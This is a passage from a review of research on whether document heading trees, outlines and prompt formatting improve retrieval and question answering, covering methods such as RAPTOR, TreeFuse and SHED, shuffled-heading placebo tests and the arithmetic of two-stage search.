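The difference between 82.6% and 76.9% shows the effect of the table of contents. The difference between 82.6% and 13.8% shows the effect of training, since both models had the table of contents. The untuned model failed partly because it did not follow the task. In about half of its errors, it named a section that had subsections or a heading that did not exist. Even among its valid answers, only about a quarter were right.

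Headings often give too little information to find a passage. One question asks what irregular armed organizations are and how states use them. The answer is in a section called "Institutional channels", under "Strategies for staying in power", but a reader could not be confident of that from the titles. Keyword search did better than both untuned models because it used the text. The untuned result is therefore evidence that an outline is a poor substitute for the text it describes, but it does not measure whether an outline helps a model that also has the text.

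Up to about half of the 5.7-point gain from the table of contents could come from avoiding invalid headings. Without the list, the tuned model had to remember every title exactly, and 3.25% of its answers were not valid lowest-level headings, compared with 0.05% for STAIR. The gain was largest for sections with few training questions, whose titles would be hardest to remember. STAIR would also need training on the handbook before searching it, and Kumar and colleagues leave use without such training to future work.

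### Building costs, faulty trees and questions across branches

Trees are quick to build when the headings already exist. Xu, Feng and colleagues extracted the heading trees of 5.8 million Wikipedia articles in about 20 minutes on eight processor cores. Writing summaries takes much longer. In tests by Haghifam and colleagues, RAPTOR took 762 seconds to build a tree for one scientific paper, while H²MT took 7.5 seconds to compute its vectors. H²MT answered questions more slowly, however, so RAPTOR took less total time after about 689 questions on the same paper.

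ToM and TreeFuse also repeat work for each question. ToM made about 42 model calls per question, and TreeFuse has to rate every node again. TreeFuse's 58.55% reduction counts only the text that the answering model reads, not the text that the smaller model reads to build and rate the tree.

A wrong tree can do more harm than no tree. About 4% of the RAPTOR summaries that Sarthi and colleagues checked contained minor invented details, but these did not spread to higher levels or noticeably affect the answers. Errors in the tree's structure matter more. In TreeFuse's tests, building the tree in three stages or from another system's chunks gave lower scores than using the full text. The general models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025 got most trees at least partly wrong. If a faulty tree placed the sick-pay passage under "Parental leave", TreeFuse would attach the wrong path to the passage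 and make the wrong answer look well supported.

The damage also depends on how the system uses the tree. H²MT discards low-scoring branches as it descends, so it cannot recover evidence inside them. MemWalker can go back if the model detects its mistake. TreeFuse rates every node, so it can still select a good subsection whose parent has a misleading title. ToM passes answers up the tree, and Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning could pass mistaken ideas up with them.

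Some questions need passages from several branches. An employee might ask which kinds of leave give more than ten weeks of full pay. The answer requires the Pay passage under every kind of leave, so a system that follows a single path will miss most of it. RAPTOR groups similar passages, which was a weakness for the question about illness but could help here by bringing the Pay passages together. The same trade-off appears in Haghifam and colleagues' results. With Qwen3-4B, H²MT beat RAPTOR by 14.3 points on scientific papers, which have real sections, but lost by 9.8 points on HotpotQA, where the answers combine facts from separate articles and the system had to build its own hierarchy.

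## Controlled tests of headings and outlines

Systems that use a document's tree usually differ from their rivals in other ways too, so a better score does not prove that the tree helped. Suppose a company adds the path "Leave > Sick leave > Pay" to the sick-pay passage in its search index, and the search improves. The path may have helped by supplying the word "sick", but there are other possible explanations:

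- Added text. Any added words shift a passage's embedding vector, and even an irrelevant label might shift it in a useful direction.
- Chunk size. Cutting a text at its headings gives chunks of different lengths from cutting it every 250 tokens, and chunk length affects search by itself.
- Tuning. Researchers may tune their own system carefully and compare it with a plain one.

Whether a tree method beats flat search can depend on the baseline. In *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026), Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal gave every method the same chunks, answering model and text budget. With 2,000 tokens of text, the model answered 77.0% of QuALITY questions correctly using a flat search, which ranks all the chunks at once, that combined keywords with embeddings. It answered 76.7% correctly using their tree method and 71.3% using a version of RAPTOR with copied sentences as summaries. Their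 tree beat keyword search on questions that combine facts from several articles, but it divides the text by position, so this gain is not evidence that topics or headings help.

The effect of outlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the tools that use them. *MARDoc* (2026) gave its own outlines to a rival system that answers questions about PDFs, and that system's accuracy rose by 2.3 points on questions about text and 1.6 points on questions about tables. The experiment also changed the system's search tools, so either change could explain the gains.

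### Real and shuffled heading paths

*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, October 2026) controlled for both added text and chunk size. The study used 200 Wikipedia Featured Articles, with 951 model-written questions, and 1,585 QASPER papers, with 4,303 questions from real readers. It excluded any Wikipedia question that shared four consecutive words with its evidence. Keyword search put a correct chunk first for only 36.3% of the Wikipedia questions and 22.7% of the QASPER questions.

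A model with 26 billion parameters, Gemma 4, read each document without its headings, divided it into sections and wrote new titles for them. The researchers then built several versions of the search index:

- Fixed-length chunks, which matched the average length of the section-based chunks in the same document.
- Fixed-length chunks with a short introduction, in which a model explains where the chunk fits in the document.
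- Chunks that follow the section boundaries, with no added text.
- The same section-based chunks with their heading paths.
- The same section-based chunks with heading paths from other documents.

The last version is the placebo. Its paths have the same format and depth as the real ones but describe the wrong text.

To score each search, Kuehlkamp and colleagues used coverage-nDCG@10. Each of the first ten results earns credit for the share of the evidence that it adds to the results above it, and credit counts for less further down the list:

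$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best order}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the new share of the evidence in result $i$. The best order uses the same set of chunks, so a version does not lose points just for splitting the evidence.

Suppose two chunks hold 60% and 40% of the sick-pay rule. If they come first and second, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4/1.585 = 0.852. This is the best possible order, so the score is 1. If the parental-pay passage comes first and pushes both down one place, the sum is 0.6/1.585 + 0.4/2 = 0.579, and the score falls to 0.579/0.852 = 0.68.

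The table gives the change in the average score from each change to the system:

| Change | Wikipedia | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at section boundaries instead of fixed lengths | +0.041 | +0.019 |
| Add heading paths to the section-based chunks | +0.011 | +0.009 |
| Use real heading paths instead of shuffled ones | +0.010 | +0.016 |
| Use section-based chunks with paths instead of fixed-length chunks with introductions | +0.022 | +0.012 |
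| Use the author's headings instead of the model's | +0.013 | +0.001 |
| Search sections first, then the chunks inside them | −0.033 | −0.015 |

The real paths beat the placebo in both collections, so the content of a path matters. Cutting the text at section boundaries helped two to four times as much as adding the path. In the handbook, such a cut would keep the end of the parental-leave passage out of the chunk on sick leave.

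These gains are small. When one chunk holds all the evidence, moving it from second place to first raises the score by 0.37, so an average gain of 0.010 is equivalent to doing this for one question in 37. The gain of 0.041 from better cuts is equivalent to doing it for one question in nine. Individual results also varied widely. On Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the change from shuffled to real paths was about 12 times the average change.

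The advantage of real paths over the shuffled-path placebo is unlikely to be due to chance. Kuehlkamp and colleagues chose their four main comparisons in advance and corrected for making four tests. They also resampled whole documents 10,000 times, because results for questions about the same document tend to be correlated. The 95% interval for the advantage was 0.002 to 0.017 on Wikipedia and 0.011 to 0.021 on QASPER. The separate gains from better cuts and from adding paths were not among the four planned comparisons.

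Shuffled paths are an imperfect control because they label passages with the wrong subject, which can itself lower scores. On Wikipedia, they scored the same as no path. On QASPER, they scored 0.109 against 0.117 for no path, so about half of the 0.016 advantage of real paths over shuffled ones came from the harm done by wrong labels.

The benefit of the paths is also little evidence that nesting helps. On Wikipedia, the score rose from 0.403 with no path to 0.412 with the first level, and two further levels added only 0.001. The path begins with the document's title, so some of the gain may come from identifying the right article among 200. A title would not help an employee searching a single handbook.

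Adding model-written introductions did worse than cutting at section boundaries with no added text. The introductions also use up space, and when the search could return only 512 tokens, including the introductions, chunks that had them covered less of the evidence than fixed-length chunks without them.

The author's headings beat Gemma's on Wikipedia but not on QASPER. Kuehlkamp and colleagues suggest that this is because 61% of the QASPER papers have only one level of headings, which limits how much the two trees can differ. They did not test whether better search led to better answers.

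*TSG Suggester* (2026) reports similar results in a narrower field, matching cloud-computing failures to troubleshooting guides. Using the guides' own hierarchy put the right guide first 2.15 percentage points more often than using flat chunks, a gain too small to confirm with a collection of that size. Matching the names of specific systems and errors added another 6.43 points.

### Searching sections before passages

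The largest loss in the table came from a two-stage search. The first stage represented each top-level section by the average of its chunks' vectors and kept the five sections closest to the question. The second stage ranked the chunks in those sections. Both stages used the same vectors as the flat search, so only the search method differed.

The first stage kept a section with evidence for 60% to 68% of the Wikipedia questions, but for only 17% to 20% of the QASPER questions, where it had to choose among about 22,000 sections.

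Suppose the first stage keeps the right section 65% of the time. If the second stage then finds the right passage 90% of the time, the whole search succeeds for 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% of questions. To match a flat search that succeeds for 60%, the second stage would have to succeed 92% of the time. Even a perfect second stage could not match a flat search that succeeds for more than 65%. For questions that need two sections, the first stage keeps both only 0.65² = 42% of the time, if it keeps each one independently.

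The measured loss was smaller than this arithmetic implies, about 8% of the flat search's score on Wikipedia and 12% on QASPER. When the chosen sections had too few chunks, the system filled the remaining places from the flat ranking. The flat search probably also failed on many of the questions whose sections the first stage dropped.

Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, cut the loss from 0.015 to 0.004 on QASPER but only from 0.033 to 0.027 on Wikipedia.

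A first stage can work well if it keeps more candidates. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), a first stage that kept 256 of 10,000 documents retained the right one for at least 93.5% of queries. It kept about one document in 39, while Kuehlkamp and colleagues' first stage kept about one QASPER section in 4,400.

The choice is also easier inside a single book. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, tested a system that picks three to seven chapters by their summaries, searches the passages inside them and adds neighbouring text to the best ones. With this system, the model answered 81.0% of 179 QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 70.4% with flat search and 79.3% when given the whole article. These articles have no chapters, so Singh and Weems divided them artificially. The gain therefore cannot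 come from the original authors' structure, and the added neighbouring text may explain part of it.

On NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, the system scored 55.7% and flat search 56.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system did slightly better on questions that require counting events across the book, but 8.6 points worse on questions about setting, which often depend on one passage. The question about sick pay also depends on one passage.

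### Trees with mistakes

Ma, Lin and Parameswaran tested the effect of faulty trees in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, published in September 2026. They gave GPT-5.4 a tree of headings and a tool that opens the text under any one of them. The model then answered 955 questions about city agendas, contracts, company filings and scientific papers. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over the four collections, and the total cost of building the trees and answering the questions:

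| Source of the tree | Accuracy (%) | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| People, taken as the true tree | 74 | 17 |
| SHED | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, from page images | 67 | 180 |
| GPT-5.4, from plain text | 65 | 173 |
| All headings on one level | 65 | 15 |
| GROBID, a tool that learned from scientific papers | 60 | 17 |
| Each heading nested under the one before it | 54 | 175 |

SHED, the researchers' own method, infers heading levels from fonts, numbering and capital letters. They call its trees robust, meaning that the text under each heading includes everything that belongs there, possibly with some extra, not that the trees withstand random errors. They proved that SHED gives such trees for documents with fairly consistent formatting, which made up 60% of a sample of 600.

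The two simplest trees return either too little text or too much. If the handbook's headings are all on one level, opening "Sick leave" returns only the text before the next heading, "Pay", and misses the rule. If each heading sits under the one before it, opening "Sick leave" returns the rest of the handbook. With the second tree, accuracy on the company filings fell to 20%, because the filings are very long and the returned text often exceeded the model's limit.

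On the scientific papers, by contrast, every tree led to a score between 74% and 76%. Ma and colleagues think that GPT-5.4 could work out the structure of a paper from the headings alone.

These tests do not cover trees that have the right shape but put a few passages in the wrong place, which is a common error. In *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory*, a system attached 83.9% of headings to the correct parent. That rose to 88.7% when the researchers corrected its record of the earlier headings, so most of its errors did not come from mistakes in that record. If errors were independent, a system that gets 84% of links right would get the two-link path "Leave > Sick leave > Pay" right about 70% of the time.

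Xu, Liao and colleagues give an example in which TreeFuse found the evidence even though its sections did not match the annotators' divisions. They note that this is one observed case, not a controlled test with deliberate errors. Such a test would move a known share of headings to the wrong parent and measure how fast accuracy fell.

### Outlines inside the prompt

The placebo results apply to search systems, where a chunk's vector cannot reflect a heading outside the chunk unless someone adds it to the chunk. A language model that reads the whole handbook can attend to the heading directly, so an outline might help less. It could instead help more by putting related headings close together.

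Ma and colleagues tested this by placing the true outline in the prompt before the full text. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, but the gain was uneven:

| Collection | Questions | Full text (%) | Outline and full text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City agendas | 107 | 59 | 78 |
| Contracts | 248 | 71 | 70 |
| Company filings | 100 | 64 | 71 |
| Scientific papers | 500 | 77 | 77 |

The average gives each collection equal weight. If every question counts equally, the gain is only about 2.6 points. The outline made no real difference on contracts or papers.

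Ma and colleagues' test documents may also have favoured outlines. They joined each question's document to others from the same collection, with a title page before each, so the model had to find the right document first. An outline could help with that step even if the levels inside each document were useless. With single documents, a model that opened sections from SHED's tree led the other methods by at most 7 points. Its lead reached 19 points with the standard combined documents and 27 points with documents twice as long.

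They also gave outlines to models that searched the text instead of reading all of it. The outline raised average accuracy from 55% to 65% with text-matching search and from 51% to 71% with embedding search. The search tools were unchanged, so they did not cause the gains. But the researchers did not test a shuffled outline, so the headings might have helped by suggesting search terms, regardless of their nesting. Xu, Feng and colleagues also did not test their router with shuffled headings.

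### Markdown, tables and plain text

Formatting can also show structure in a prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) compared Markdown, plain text, tables and flowing prose by presenting the same facts in each. The facts came from an invented reference book with 8,780 entries on star systems, guilds and creatures. No model could have seen the book in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

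Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models, which stronger models have since overtaken. Up to a nominal length of 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. Eliav reports five cases at longer lengths in which the formats differed:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown (%) | Plain text (%) | Prose (%) | Table (%) |
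|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128K | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256K | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512K | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256K | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512K | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 |

Plain text was best for Sonnet at 512K, tied with tables for Gemini at 256K, and was the worst format in the other three cases. These figures do not support Eliav's statement that plain text tied for best in three of the other four cases, but they do support Eliav's main conclusion that no format is best for every model and length.

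Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so Gemini's gaps amount to three or four responses out of 60.

The largest version took 374,000 tokens in plain text, 471,000 in Markdown and 512,000 as tables, so plain text may have helped Sonnet at that size simply because the input was shorter. Length cannot explain Haiku's result, because plain text was the shortest format there too and performed by far the worst.

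Refusals explain part of Sonnet's decline. With Markdown at 512K, about 15 of its 20 wrong answers were statements that it had too little information. When it did give an answer, it was right in about 40 of 45 cases (89%). Markdown may have made Sonnet less willing to answer without making the facts much harder to find.

Refusals also rose with context length on questions that contained a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star. Haiku refused none of these at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000, while Sonnet's rate rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. A measure of context rot that counts only right answers would not distinguish these refusals from failures to find the text. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the book, although a model that refused everything would have done equally well.

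Eliav also tested formats for instructions, asking the models to write an essay that followed 10 to 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them in any format. At 160 rules, the share that a model followed changed by up to 8.7 percentage points when Eliav moved the rules between the system prompt and the user's message, rising for some models and falling for others. Switching between Markdown and plain text had a smaller effect, up to 4.8 points for the larger Qwen model and at most about two points for the others.

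None of this tests nesting. The Markdown version has a heading for each entry, but the entries form a flat list. Each entry also has a unique name, unlike the handbook's two Pay sections.
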